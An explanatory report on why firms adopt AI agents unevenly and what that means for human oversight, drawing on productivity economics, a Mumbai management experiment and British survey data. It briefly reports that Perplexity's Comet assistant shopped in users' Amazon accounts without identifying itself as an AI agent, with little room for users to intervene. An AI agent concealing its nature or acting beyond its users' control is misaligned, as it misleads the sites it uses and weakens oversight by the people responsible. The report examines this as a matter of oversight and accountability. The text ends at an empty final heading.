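# Uneven adoption of AI agents across firms and what it means for oversight

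## Firms, AI agents and oversight: what the terms mean and how firms differ

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as files, web browsers or company software. Companies now use agents for programming, customer service, accounting and other office work, but some firms hand them a large part of their daily work while others in the same industry barely use them. Economists are familiar with such gaps, since firms that make the same product have long differed in how much they produce from the same inputs and in how well their managers run them.

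Uneven use also matters for oversight, meaning the ways people can know what an agent does, check it, correct it and stop it. A heavy user (a firm among the most intensive users of agents in its comparison group) may produce more agent work than its staff can check. A late adopter (a firm that uses agents little or not at all while comparable firms use them) may have no oversight procedures ready when it starts. Whether these are separate problems, and whether the gap in use will close by itself, depends partly on what counts as using an agent and on why firms differ.

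### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

When a supplier emails an invoice, a clerk can paste the text into a chatbot and ask which account the cost belongs to, but the clerk still has to read the answer and type the entry into the accounting system.

Microsoft offers an agent for the same job inside Business Central, its accounting and business management software. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, the agent monitors a mailbox, picks up each PDF, extracts the details, looks for the supplier in the company's records, proposes how to book each line and prepares a draft. An employee with the role of "agent supervisor" reviews the draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. If the agent cannot match the supplier, it stops and asks for help. The supervisor can tell it to create a new supplier record, but that record stays blocked until a person unblocks it. Companies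 usually telephone a new supplier's finance department before paying it, and in many places they must do so to pass an audit.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes agents by the loop they work in. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Its behavior depends on the model, the instructions and limits around the model, the tools, and the environment in which it runs. A model without tools can read a receipt but cannot file it, so two firms that use the same model may face quite different risks.

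The boundary between agents and chatbots is blurry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, includes only systems that make at least three tool calls on their own and can change things in their surroundings, among other criteria. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with OpenAI's agent Codex used an external tool, but so did 21.9% of exchanges with its chatbot ChatGPT (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI*). Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, regards agents as a way of deploying AI rather than a separate technology. A firm that has had a chatbot for years may therefore start using agents when its vendor updates the product, and a survey about "AI" use in general will miss the change.

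### What "adoption" can mean

Adoption, in its plain sense, is whether a firm uses a technology at all. The word covers at least four stages:

- **Access.** The firm's software includes an agent, or staff have accounts, whether or not anyone uses them.
- **Occasional use.** A few employees try it on an odd task.
- **Regular use in one function.** The accounts department, say, uses it every week and the rest of the firm does not.
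- **Delegation of whole tasks.** The agent takes the invoice from inbox to draft, and people check the result.

Delegation also varies in degree. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes arrangements in which a person approves every action, approves the significant ones, approves only the critical ones, or merely observes.

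Much of the research does not distinguish between these stages. Castellacci reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and criticizes the literature for using "adopting", "using", "investing in" and "implementing" AI almost interchangeably. The wording of a survey question can more than double the reported rate of AI use. In the US, 7% of firms report using AI to produce goods or services, while 17% report using it in any business function. Both figures cover AI in general, not agents specifically.

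Intensity of use, meaning how much an adopting firm uses the technology, for example per worker, can show a different pattern from adoption. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, counted output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. Among people with business accounts, 17.3% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 63.3% of all the tokens that business accounts generated on the two products. The pattern also appears within a single occupation. For the average engineer with a business account, Codex produced 26.8% of the tokens, but it produced 88.3% of the tokens of all engineers pooled. The first figure gives each engineer equal weight, including the many who never open Codex, while heavy users dominate the second. Because an agent generates a lot of text on the way to a result, its share of tokens probably overstates its share of useful work.

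### Three layers of oversight

The firm that deploys an agent can do most of the oversight. It sets the agent's permissions, keeps logs, reviews its work and can stop it. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says that the company's invoice agent has its own user identity, so the accounting system records which actions the agent took, and that administrators can switch it off. Reviewing the agent's work takes staff time, though. The agent handles up to 500 invoices a day, and if a person spends two minutes on each draft, checking that many takes nearly 17 hours, or about two full-time employees. A firm's review capacity is the number of hours of competent checking it can give to its agents' work, and cheap agents can quickly produce more than the firm can check.

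IMDA acknowledges that constant human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and advises firms to keep human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. In one of its case studies, the company Dayos sorts support tickets by how much damage a mistake could do. Its agent resolves the lowest tier, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. However, Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for permission. IMDA suggests that firms track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a very low rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them.

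The vendor decides what the firm can see and control, mostly through defaults. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that run on their own, and on some business platforms a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. These counts come from public documents up to the end of 2025, not from testing, so some products may offer more control and monitoring than they document. The researchers also note that the platform cannot foresee how each customer will use an agent, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Better documentation would only partly close this gap. Defaults can also change, and Microsoft intends to make some steps in the invoice process optional over time. It stores the agent's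 full prompts and responses for only 20 days, far less than the year between annual audits.

Auditors, government agencies and courts form the remaining layer, outside the firm. Auditors work largely through the firm, as the blocked supplier record shows. Government agencies issue advice and, in some sectors, supervise. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies published guidance on adopting agents, warning that agents could gain more access than intended and leave gaps in accountability. Courts decide who is legally responsible. Amazon sued Perplexity because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts at their request without identifying itself as an AI agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A district court sided with Amazon in March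 2026 and issued a preliminary injunction, which the federal appeals court for the western states vacated on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes the holding: under the main US anti-hacking statute, on these facts, the user "accesses" the website and the AI tool does not. The ruling covers only one statute and a preliminary order. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet gave users no easy way to intervene once they had sent a request, so the person to whom the law attributes the access may have had little control over it.

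### Productivity dispersion

Productivity is output per unit of input. To compare plants that use different mixes of machines and workers, economists use total factor productivity, the *A* in

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*, *M*),

where *Y* is output and *F* combines capital, labor and materials. Two plants with identical inputs and different output differ in *A*. Productivity dispersion is the spread of this measure between firms or plants in the same industry.

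Syverson's (2010) survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that in narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, the average gap in log productivity between the 90th and 10th percentile plants is 0.651. The more productive plant therefore makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs (e^0.651 ≈ 1.92). In an industry one standard deviation above that average, the ratio is about 2.3. Other economists found average ratios above 5 to 1 in China and India.

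The gaps also last, with plants keeping roughly 60 to 80% of their lead or lag from one year to the next. If that rate held, between 8 and 33% of a lead would remain after five years. Even so, an industry can stay widely spread, because some plants fall behind while others catch up.

Total factor productivity is the part of output that measured inputs fail to explain, so it includes unmeasured differences in the quality of workers or equipment. Researchers usually observe revenue rather than physical output, which makes a plant that can charge high prices look efficient. Price differences do not account for the gaps, however, since the spread is even larger where researchers can count physical units. The figures describe manufacturing plants well before AI agents existed, and they show only that large differences between similar businesses are normal.

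### A threshold model of adoption

Differences between firms are enough to make a technology spread gradually, even if every firm knows about it and calculates correctly. Suppose a firm adopts when

*g* × *m* × *L* > *F*,

where *g* is the gain per worker over the period in which the firm wants its money back, *m* is management quality (1 for an average firm), *L* is the number of workers and *F* is the fixed cost of connecting systems, training staff and reorganizing work. Dividing by *g* × *m* gives the size above which adoption pays: *L* > *F* / (*g* × *m*).

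With *F* = $100,000 and *g* = $500, an average firm needs more than 200 workers. A badly run firm (*m* = 0.5) gets half as much from each worker and needs more than 400, while a very well run firm (*m* = 2) needs more than 100. Doubling *g* halves each threshold. The last column of the table adds an invented industry in which the median *m* × *L* is 50 and about two-thirds of firms are within a factor of two of it.

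| Gain per worker (*g*) | Threshold, *m* = 0.5 | Threshold, *m* = 1 | Threshold, *m* = 2 | Share of firms adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 2% |
| $1,000 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 16% |
| $2,000 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| $4,000 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 84% |
| $8,000 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 98% |

As *g* rises steadily, the share of firms that have adopted grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, forming an S-curve. A falling *F* has the same effect. If every firm were identical, all of them would adopt at once when *g* passed $2,000. If firms were more spread out, the first would adopt earlier and the last would adopt later. With two-thirds of firms within a factor of four of the median, for example, 16% would have adopted when *g* reached $500, and 16% would still not have adopted at $8,000.

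Size largely determines which firms adopt here, because firms differ far more in headcount than they plausibly do in management. Adoption rates therefore depend heavily on how firms are weighted. For example, if one firm has 1,000 workers, nine have 50 each, and all have *m* = 1, only the largest adopts at a threshold of 200. The firm-weighted adoption rate, which counts every firm once, is then 10%, while the employment-weighted rate, which counts firms by their workers, is 69%.

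*F* also includes the cost of oversight. Suppose $40,000 of the $100,000 pays for setting permissions, keeping logs and training reviewers. Skipping all this lowers the threshold from 200 workers to 120, so firms between those sizes profit from adoption only if they cut spending on oversight. Time spent checking the agent's work reduces *g*, which gives large firms a similar incentive to check less.

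The weakest assumption is probably that good management multiplies the gain. An agent might instead supply the routine discipline that a badly run firm lacks. If so, a higher *m* would reduce the gain. Evidence on management scores and AI use in British firms is relevant here. The model also treats adoption as a yes-or-no decision and leaves out how intensively firms use agents.

The threshold explanation leaves out learning from others. Firms often wait until they see a neighbor succeed, which also produces an S-curve, because adoption is slow at first when there are few examples to copy and slow again at the end when few firms are left to persuade. The shape of a diffusion curve therefore cannot show whether late adopters lack information or sit below a threshold. The difference matters because demonstrations should bring in firms that lack information, while firms below a threshold need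 cheaper tools, better management or more scale. An experiment in Indian textile mills tried to separate such explanations for the adoption of management practices that predate AI agents.

Competition is also missing, and it can either encourage or discourage adoption. Once rivals have adopted and cut their prices, the next firm may gain less by adopting, but it also loses more by staying out. Castellacci gives the example of a retailer that subscribes to a standard recommendation service. Its competitors can buy the same service, so the retailer gains no advantage and adopts only to avoid falling behind. Some firms also follow fashion, buying a technology because enough others have, whatever the value of *g*. Many of them probably stop at access or occasional use, but they may still be counted as adopters in a yes-or-no survey.

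## Indian textile mills: why better practices spread slowly

The threshold model assumes that a firm stays away from a technology because adopting it would not be profitable. An experiment in weaving mills near Mumbai tests that assumption. Researchers helped some mills adopt factory routines that had long been standard elsewhere, such as logging defects and servicing looms, then measured whether those mills did better. The routines involved no AI, so the results apply to agents only where the reasons for delay are similar.

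### The experiment

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues worked with 17 firms that ran 28 plants making cotton fabric. The average firm had about 270 employees, annual sales of $7.5 million and 20 years in business, and ranked in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers by both employment and sales. Each firm's directors all came from one family. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports in its summary, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, that many yarn stores had no formal system and that 19% of factory labor went into checking and mending cloth.

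The consultants focused on 38 practices in factory operations, quality control, inventory, human resources, and sales and orders. A plant's management score here is the share of these practices it followed. Before the experiment, 93% of the plants that would receive help recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way to analyze the records and act on them.

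The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to the treatment group and 6 to the control group. Consultants from an international firm spent about 15 working days in each experimental plant in both groups, then gave the plant a detailed report with recommendations. They returned only to the 14 treatment plants, for about 15 days a month over four months, to help managers put the recommended practices in place. Afterwards, both groups received a day or two of advice a month in return for their data. Senior managers took part at least one day a week, according to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps records of such trials.

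Treatment plants raised their average score from 0.25 to 0.60, and control plants went from 0.28 to 0.40. More than 100 other plants around Mumbai did not change on average. In the treatment plants, defects fell by roughly half and output rose by 9.4% relative to the control plants. Total factor productivity rose by 16.6% in the first year because the plants made more cloth while holding less stock and using less labor for mending.

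The researchers estimated the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant per year. They calculated this from the gains in quality, inventory and output, so it is less certain than the output figure. In a later draft of their follow-up study, Bloom and colleagues put the one-year return on the market cost of the consulting at 130%. That implies a price of about $250,000 per plant, which the extra profit would repay in about nine months. If these estimates are even roughly right, the better practices were well worth their cost, yet the mills had not adopted them.

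### Why the owners had not acted

Better practices seem to have spread slowly mainly because mill owners lacked information, although J-PAL calls the evidence for this speculative. Owners apparently did not believe that widespread practices, such as measuring defects, machine downtime and stock, would raise profits. They often had not heard of rarer ones, such as daily factory meetings or standard operating procedures.

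A lack of information about what to change cannot fully explain the slow spread. Control plants received a report on their own factory with specific recommendations, yet they improved by 12 percentage points, compared with 35 in the treatment plants. Many directors were skeptical at first, so the consultants often started with the easiest quality and inventory changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones once results appeared. Seeing fewer faults in their own cloth may have persuaded owners in a way that a report could not. But the treatment plants also had consultants on site to set up the new routines, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of this help.

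*Does Management Matter?* argues that competition had not forced out mills that ignored profitable practices because limits on managers' time kept better-run firms from expanding. Owners were reluctant to delegate important decisions outside the family, so even a good mill could grow only as far as the family could supervise it. One treatment firm was closing at the time of the follow-up because its owner had died without a close male relative to take over, and his widow had decided to sell. But treatment firms opened more plants than control firms within three years, which suggests that better systems let the same family run more plants.

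### What lasted and what spread

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the mills in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018), and all 17 firms agreed to take part again. Every treatment plant had improved by 2011, but all had slipped by 2017, to an average score of 0.46, losing 40% of the gain. Control plants fell to 0.32 and lost about two-thirds of their smaller gain. These results matched neither the common view at the consulting company where two of the researchers had once worked, that such changes last about three years, nor the view Toyota made famous, that good systems lead to continuous improvement.

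One possible reason is that the practices support one another, so a few adopted alone are less likely to last. For example, a mill cannot manage its stock levels scientifically until it records all its yarn transactions. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were few plants.

The data are less clear than the researchers' summary suggests about whether the gap between the groups narrowed. The difference in average scores was 20 points in 2011 and 14 in 2017, but the researchers' regression, which adjusts for each plant's starting score, gives gaps of 20.6 and 19.7 points. By either measure, the gap had not closed after more than six years.

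Managers in the treatment plants had abandoned 16.7% of the 38 practices since 2011, and the arrival of a new plant manager accounted for 9.9 of those percentage points. Plants also commonly dropped practices because directors became busy with other business, such as finance or real estate. In some cases the firm decided that a practice was not worth the trouble.

Some practices lasted much better than others. No plant dropped any of 14 practices after adopting them. Recording defects by type, disposing of old stock, maintaining machines before they broke and monitoring machine downtime daily all lasted. Plants were most likely to drop written procedures posted on the wall, daily monitoring of defects and daily meetings about quality. Several of these needed a manager's attention every day, and the benefit of one day's effort was presumably hard to see.

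The practices spread well inside firms but little between them. Five plants in treatment firms received no consulting, but their scores rose by 17.5 points by August 2010 because the directors copied what they had seen work. By 2017 these plants scored 0.47, level with the plants that the consultants had helped. From 2011 to 2017, plants in control firms added only 2.6% of the practices, mostly by copying firms outside the experiment, and the researchers found no control firm that said it had learned from a treatment firm.

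The productivity gain also seems to have lasted, though the evidence is thinner. The team could not afford to collect output data again, so it counted looms per employee, which had risen by 51% relative to the control firms by 2017. In a survey of 113 textile firms, looms per employee was linked to output per worker, and Bloom and colleagues used that link to infer a 35% gain in labor productivity. However, a firm could also raise its looms per employee by buying more automated looms, whatever its management. Treatment firms also later hired more consultants at their own expense and adopted marketing practices that the original project had not covered.

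### The least productive 40% of firms

Seventeen mills in one city cannot show how weak firms behave in general. In *Last but Not Least*, Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues (2024) used data on firms' productivity in 13 countries, 11 of them European, from 1995 to 2014. They studied the least productive 40% of firms, which they call "laggards", though these firms are not necessarily late to adopt any particular technology.

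A firm in this group may be a failing business that survives because competition is weak, a local service or family business with little scope to grow, a sound firm having a bad year, or a new firm that has not yet reached its potential. The last explanation fits the data best, since firms in the group are younger and smaller than others and their productivity grows faster. *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants*, an OECD policy paper, adds that the younger firms in the group catch up more quickly. The Mumbai mills were old and large by Indian standards, so the usual pull toward better practice may have been weaker for them.

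Berlingieri and colleagues model catching up roughly as

growth = *π* × frontier growth + *σ* × gap + other factors,

where the frontier is the most productive group of firms in the same country and industry, and the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the frontier's productivity and the weaker group's a year earlier. The gap stands for knowledge that the weaker firms could still pick up, and *σ* is the speed at which they do so.

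As an invented example, suppose that without catch-up the weaker group would grow three percentage points a year more slowly than the frontier. The gap in log productivity then settles where *σ* × gap = 0.03. If *σ* is 0.10, the gap is 0.30 and the frontier is about 35% more productive. Halving *σ* to 0.05 doubles the gap to 0.60, which makes the frontier about 82% more productive. Slower catch-up therefore leaves a permanently wider spread, even though the weaker firms keep learning.

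In the data, lagging firms catch up more slowly in industries that rely heavily on digital technology or skilled workers, and productivity also varies more across firms in those industries. The researchers' explanation is that firms there need more absorptive capacity, the ability to take in new knowledge and use it. A firm has to change how it works as well as buy the technology, and the knowledge of how to do that is hard to copy.

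Comparisons between countries support this. The slowdown in digital and skill-intensive industries is generally worse in countries where workers' education is poorly matched to their jobs, or where small firms pay much higher interest rates than large ones. It is milder where governments directly fund more business research and development.

These are correlations, and countries with different lending conditions also differ in many other ways. Catch-up is probably weaker than it looks, because researchers can calculate a firm's growth only if it survives to the next year, and because a firm recovering from a bad year looks like one that is learning. The data end in 2014 and cover digital technology in general, so they provide no direct evidence about AI agents.

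### Which barriers apply to an agent bought by subscription

Some of these barriers largely disappear for AI agents. The consulting would have cost each Mumbai plant around $250,000, whereas a firm can pay for an agent by the month and cancel if it is disappointed. Tight credit should matter less, at least until the firm needs to connect its systems or reorganize its work. Nearly all owners will know that agents exist, because vendors add them to software that firms already use. A vendor wants to sell the same agent to every firm in an industry, while a mill had little reason to teach its routines to its rivals. Access to agents should therefore spread between firms much faster than the 38 practices did.

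Doubt about the benefits is harder to remove. An owner can know about an invoice agent and still not believe it would save money. The firm can easily test the agent by running it on last month's invoices and comparing the results with the clerk's work, but the comparison means little if the firm does not know how often the clerk makes mistakes. The mills that recorded defects without analyzing them had the same problem. Firms that measure their own work badly will struggle to tell whether an agent is helping, and may also miss the harm it does.

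Firms can also have a good reason to wait that the mills lacked. The 38 practices were old and stable, so a mill that delayed lost money. Agents are improving and getting cheaper, so a firm that starts next year may get a better product and avoid early users' mistakes. A low rate of agent use today is therefore weaker evidence of bad management than a missing defect log was in 2008. Waiting makes less sense if a firm needs a year of practice before it can use agents well.

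Managers' time remains a serious constraint, because someone has to choose the agent's tasks, set its permissions and rearrange work around it. Good advice may not be enough, since the control plants received it and did comparatively little with it. If a firm needs outside experts to do this work, adoption will cost more than the low subscription price suggests.

But agents might relieve the same shortage. An agent could do clerical jobs every night, such as sorting defects by type and updating efficiency charts, which might preserve some of the routines that the mills dropped. It might also appeal to owners who are unwilling to give an outside manager control. If agents let well-run family firms expand, these firms could take customers from badly run ones, and the gap in agent use would close partly because some late adopters went out of business.

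The skills barrier probably limits how much firms use agents more than whether they adopt them. Employees can instruct an agent in ordinary language, so they need less skill to start, but they still need skill to judge the result. A firm without a competent programmer can have an agent write software but cannot properly check it. More use of agents at such firms could mean more unchecked work.

Staff turnover may cause a different problem for agents than it did for the mills. When a plant manager left, the plant often went back to its old practices. An agent can keep running after the employee who set it up leaves, even if the remaining staff no longer know why its limits were set or no longer check its work. Mandatory review, as with Microsoft's invoice agent, only partly protects against this.

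The mills' experience also suggests that oversight is more likely to last when managers quickly notice the effects of skipping it. Managers kept watching for stopped looms, which reduced output immediately, but many gave up the daily review of defects. Sampling an agent's finished work every two weeks is more like the defect review, because a manager who skips it once will usually notice no difference.

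## British firms: management quality and the adoption of AI

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked British firms about both management and AI in the same survey, whereas the Mumbai experiment measured management but involved no AI. Using the ONS data, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *More than just plug and play* that firms with better management in 2020 were modestly more likely to use AI in 2023. The ONS collected the answers about AI between December 2023 and March 2024, before firms used agents widely, so the results concern AI in general.

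### How researchers score management

The ONS bases its management score on multiple-choice questions in four areas:

- continuous improvement: whether the firm only reacts to problems or has a process for preventing them
- key performance indicators (KPIs): how many measures of performance the firm tracks, such as late deliveries, and how often managers and staff review them
- targets: how the firm sets goals, explains them to staff and rewards people for meeting them
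- employment practices: how the firm promotes people, trains them and deals with poor performance

Coyle and colleagues averaged the answers to 16 questions to give each firm a score from 0 to 1. The mean in their main sample was 0.59 and the standard deviation was 0.16. The score measures how structured a firm's management is, which is not quite the same as how good its decisions are. For example, a firm that reviews ten useless indicators every week would score well. The answers also come from the firms themselves, whereas the consultants in Mumbai could see the factory floor.

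Interviewers for the World Management Survey question managers in many countries. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for it and acts when someone keeps performing badly. Their index covers only personnel management, so it overlaps mostly with the last of the four ONS areas.

### How much more the better-managed firms used AI

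The ONS approached more than 53,000 businesses with at least 10 employees for its 2023 survey, which excluded agriculture, finance and the public sector, and 27% responded. Coyle and colleagues matched these responses with those from the 2020 survey and found 7,525 firms that had answered the questions about technology. Of these, 8.6% used AI in their processes, 9.2% had tested it without going further, 18.5% thought it applicable but had not tried it, and 13.6% did not know. The remaining half said AI was not applicable to their business.

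The main comparison is between the users and the firms that thought AI applicable but had not tried it. After the researchers dropped firms with incomplete data, 1,292 remained, of which about a third used AI. They estimated

P(firm uses AI in 2023) = *β* × (management score in 2020) + controls,

where the controls are size, industry, age, region and productivity. The estimate of *β* was 0.26. A firm with a score of 1 would therefore be 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than a similar firm with a score of 0, but few firms are near either extreme. A more realistic difference of one standard deviation goes with about 4 points. The researchers also compared firms in the upper half of the scores with similar firms in the lower half. The upper half used AI 5 to 10 points more often, depending on the matching method, against a rate of 27.5% in the lower half.

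Management is only one of many influences on AI adoption. AI users had an average management score of 0.610, compared with 0.586 for other firms. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-user would score higher than a randomly chosen user about 46% of the time.

The gap looks larger in official figures from the same survey. Bick and colleagues reproduce ONS results in which 2% of firms in the bottom tenth of management scores used AI, compared with 20% in the top tenth. These rates include firms that consider AI irrelevant and are not adjusted for firm size. Large firms tend to have more structured management and to use more AI, so size probably accounts for part of the difference. The ONS still found a link between management scores and AI use after adjusting for size, age, industry and region.

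### Robots, software and the meaning of "not applicable"

Coyle and colleagues ran the same test on four other technologies. Management quality predicted the use of cloud computing, but with a *β* of 0.115, less than half the figure for AI. For robotics, specialized software and specialized equipment, the estimates were close to zero. The researchers infer that AI makes particular demands on managers. Its output varies, so someone has to judge it and fit it into the work, and firms often have to discover which tasks it is useful for.

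The contrast between AI and software is weaker than it looks. Among firms that either used specialized software or thought it applicable but had not tried it, 93% were users, which left little variation in adoption for management quality to explain. The same was true of cloud computing (93%) and specialized equipment (89%). When the researchers also counted firms that answered "not applicable" as non-users, in an appendix, the estimate of *β* rose to 0.30 for software and for cloud computing, and to 0.16 for equipment, compared with 0.21 for AI.

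Whether to exclude firms that answered "not applicable" depends on why they gave that answer. A cleaning company may be right that it has no use for design software. But a badly run firm might say the same about AI because nobody there has looked into it, and excluding such firms would hide part of the effect of management. The finding on robots is more robust. Only 40% of the firms in that comparison used robots, so there was plenty of variation to explain, and *β* was just 0.07 even with the "not applicable" firms included.

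### Which practices predict AI use

The researchers also tested each part of the score separately. For each part, the table shows how much more likely a firm with the top score is to use AI than a similar firm with the bottom score, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically different from zero at the 10% level.

| Part of the score | Measured in 2020 | Measured in 2020, adjusted for data analysis | Measured in 2023 |
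|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous improvement | 9.6 | 6.2 | 24.7* |
| KPIs | 21.9* | 13.7 | 20.0* |
| Targets | 16.5* | 13.6* | 18.4* |
| Employment practices | 8.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

In the 2020 scores, monitoring practices (tracking KPIs and setting targets) matter most for AI adoption. Coyle and colleagues suggest that these practices give departments a shared way to decide where AI is worth using and who is responsible for what. The estimate for KPIs shrinks and loses significance once the researchers control for how many kinds of data analysis a firm does, so part of it may only reflect that firms with a lot of data have more use for AI. Continuous improvement matters most in the 2023 scores, possibly because using AI had already changed how firms worked. Setting targets is the only practice that passes all three tests.

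Among firms with several sites, those that made decisions about new products only at headquarters were about 6 percentage points less likely to use AI than those that let sites decide. People close to the work may be better at spotting uses for AI, although the researchers warn that the two groups of firms may differ in other ways.

### Workers whose employers encourage AI

Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the US and six European countries in mid-2025 and early 2026. In the second round, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the European countries. The question listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, so the results do not separate agents from chatbots.

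The researchers then calculated how much of the gap would disappear if European countries had the same mix of workers and firms as the US. The mix accounted for 6.1 points (55%) of the average gap of 10.9 points across both rounds. Industry, occupation and firm size explained two-thirds of those 6.1 points, and workers' age, education and sex explained the rest. The mix accounted for the whole gap in Sweden but none of it in Britain, where workers would use AI slightly less than they do if the country had the American mix.

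Management could explain the rest. A worker whose employer scored one standard deviation higher on the personnel index was 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. That is more than twice the roughly 4 points in the ONS data, even though the index covers the kind of practice that mattered least there. Both studies found that better-managed firms use more AI, but they differ on which practices matter. The personnel index figure may be larger partly because the same workers rated their employer and reported their own AI use, so those enthusiastic about both their job and new tools would raise the correlation.

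The index seems to be linked to AI use mainly through what employers do about AI. Once the researchers controlled for whether an employer encouraged AI use, provided tools and offered training, the index no longer predicted anything. Among workers with neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if not. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026), encouragement and the mix of workers and firms together account for 67% of the gap with the US in Britain and more than 95% in the other five countries.

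Brookings' *Mind the gap* (2026), a summary of the paper, goes further and attributes most of the gap to management practices. The paper itself establishes only a correlation, which could also arise because employers encourage AI where it is already useful, or because people who use AI are more likely to remember being told about it. Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, asks whether European employers encourage AI less because they are adapting sensibly to their labor laws and regulations, or because of problems inside the firm such as poor information and resistance to change. Better management would help mainly in the second case.

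### The productivity J-curve

A firm that eventually gains from a new technology may become less productive at first. Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of output a year. The firm adopts AI, and ten of them spend the year redesigning the work and training colleagues. Output falls to $9 million with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The following year the ten return to their usual work, the new process is better, and output reaches $11.5 million. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

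Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described this productivity J-curve in 2021. The dip can be partly an accounting effect, because the ten workers produced a better way of working, which statistics rarely count as output. Counting it at its cost of $1 million would bring the first year's output back to $10 million.

The productivity losses in US factories appear to have been real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied AI in production using US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses for 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI accumulated half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Productivity was 1.33 percentage points lower at plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher.

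That simple comparison could make AI look better than it is, because the plants that expect the most from AI tend to adopt it first. To correct for this, the researchers relied on differences in AI use linked to whether plants reported lacking AI skills. The estimated loss then grew to about 60 points. This figure applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on finding skilled people. It also assumes that a shortage of AI skills affects productivity only through AI use. That is doubtful, since such plants may lack other skills too, so the direction of the estimate is more credible than its size.

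Plants that had adopted AI by 2017 grew faster in revenue, labor productivity and employment over the next four years. But McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison covers only firms that survived, so it overstates the gains a firm could expect when it started using AI.

Among American firms that adopted AI, older ones lost the most productivity. They often stopped tracking KPIs and production targets, which accounted for about a third of their loss. British firms that tracked such measures were more likely to adopt AI, but the American evidence suggests that adoption can also lead firms to stop tracking them.

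Agents may not follow the same curve, since a firm can try one without moving any machines. But Sadun expects a steeper dip for generative AI than for earlier technologies, because firms do not know in advance which tasks it will suit and experts may resist tools that devalue their knowledge. If she is right, the dip adds to the fixed cost in the threshold model, and firms with little spare cash will wait longer. Late adopters that watch their rivals during the dip will also see mostly losses, so waiting will seem sensible to them.

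Economists disagreed in early 2026 about whether the US economy had reached the upswing. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the factory study, saw the upswing in revised figures that lowered 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept expanding. Another economist, Torsten Slok, saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation. National figures cannot show which firms are gaining.

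### Does good management cause adoption?

Three pieces of evidence suggest that good management makes firms more likely to adopt AI. Coyle and colleagues measured management in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the recent wave of AI tools cannot have produced the scores. The link also holds when they control for a firm's other technologies, and better-managed firms without AI were more likely to plan to adopt it in 2024.

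The management score also does not seem to be just a stand-in for general success, since productivity in 2020 did not predict AI use in Britain. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a mandatory survey of about 28,500 US factories, 22.8% of which used some AI in 2021. Structured management and size predicted AI use, but earlier productivity did not.

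The timing argument has a gap because the ONS first asked about AI in its 2023 survey, so some of the users may have started before 2020. The timing also doesn't rule out lasting differences between firms. The most obvious is education, since Bick and colleagues found that university graduates were 25 points more likely to use AI than other workers. Coyle and colleagues did not adjust for education, and firms with structured management may well employ more graduates. AI was also newer in 2023 than the other technologies. Management may matter more for any technology in its early years, before vendors have simplified the product and firms can copy one another, and Coyle and colleagues accept this possibility.

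Good management probably causes some AI adoption, since the link appears in several countries and with several measures, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A trial like the one in Mumbai that also tracked firms' use of AI would give much better evidence.

The evidence favors building the threshold model on the assumption that good management makes adoption more worthwhile. Badly run firms were slower to adopt AI, at least until 2023, whereas they should have been quicker if AI mainly supplied the discipline they lack. They may have been slower because they would have gained less or because adoption would have been harder or more expensive for them, and adoption data alone cannot show which. Agents could change the pattern if they need less organizing than the tools of 2023.

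### Late adopters as weak overseers

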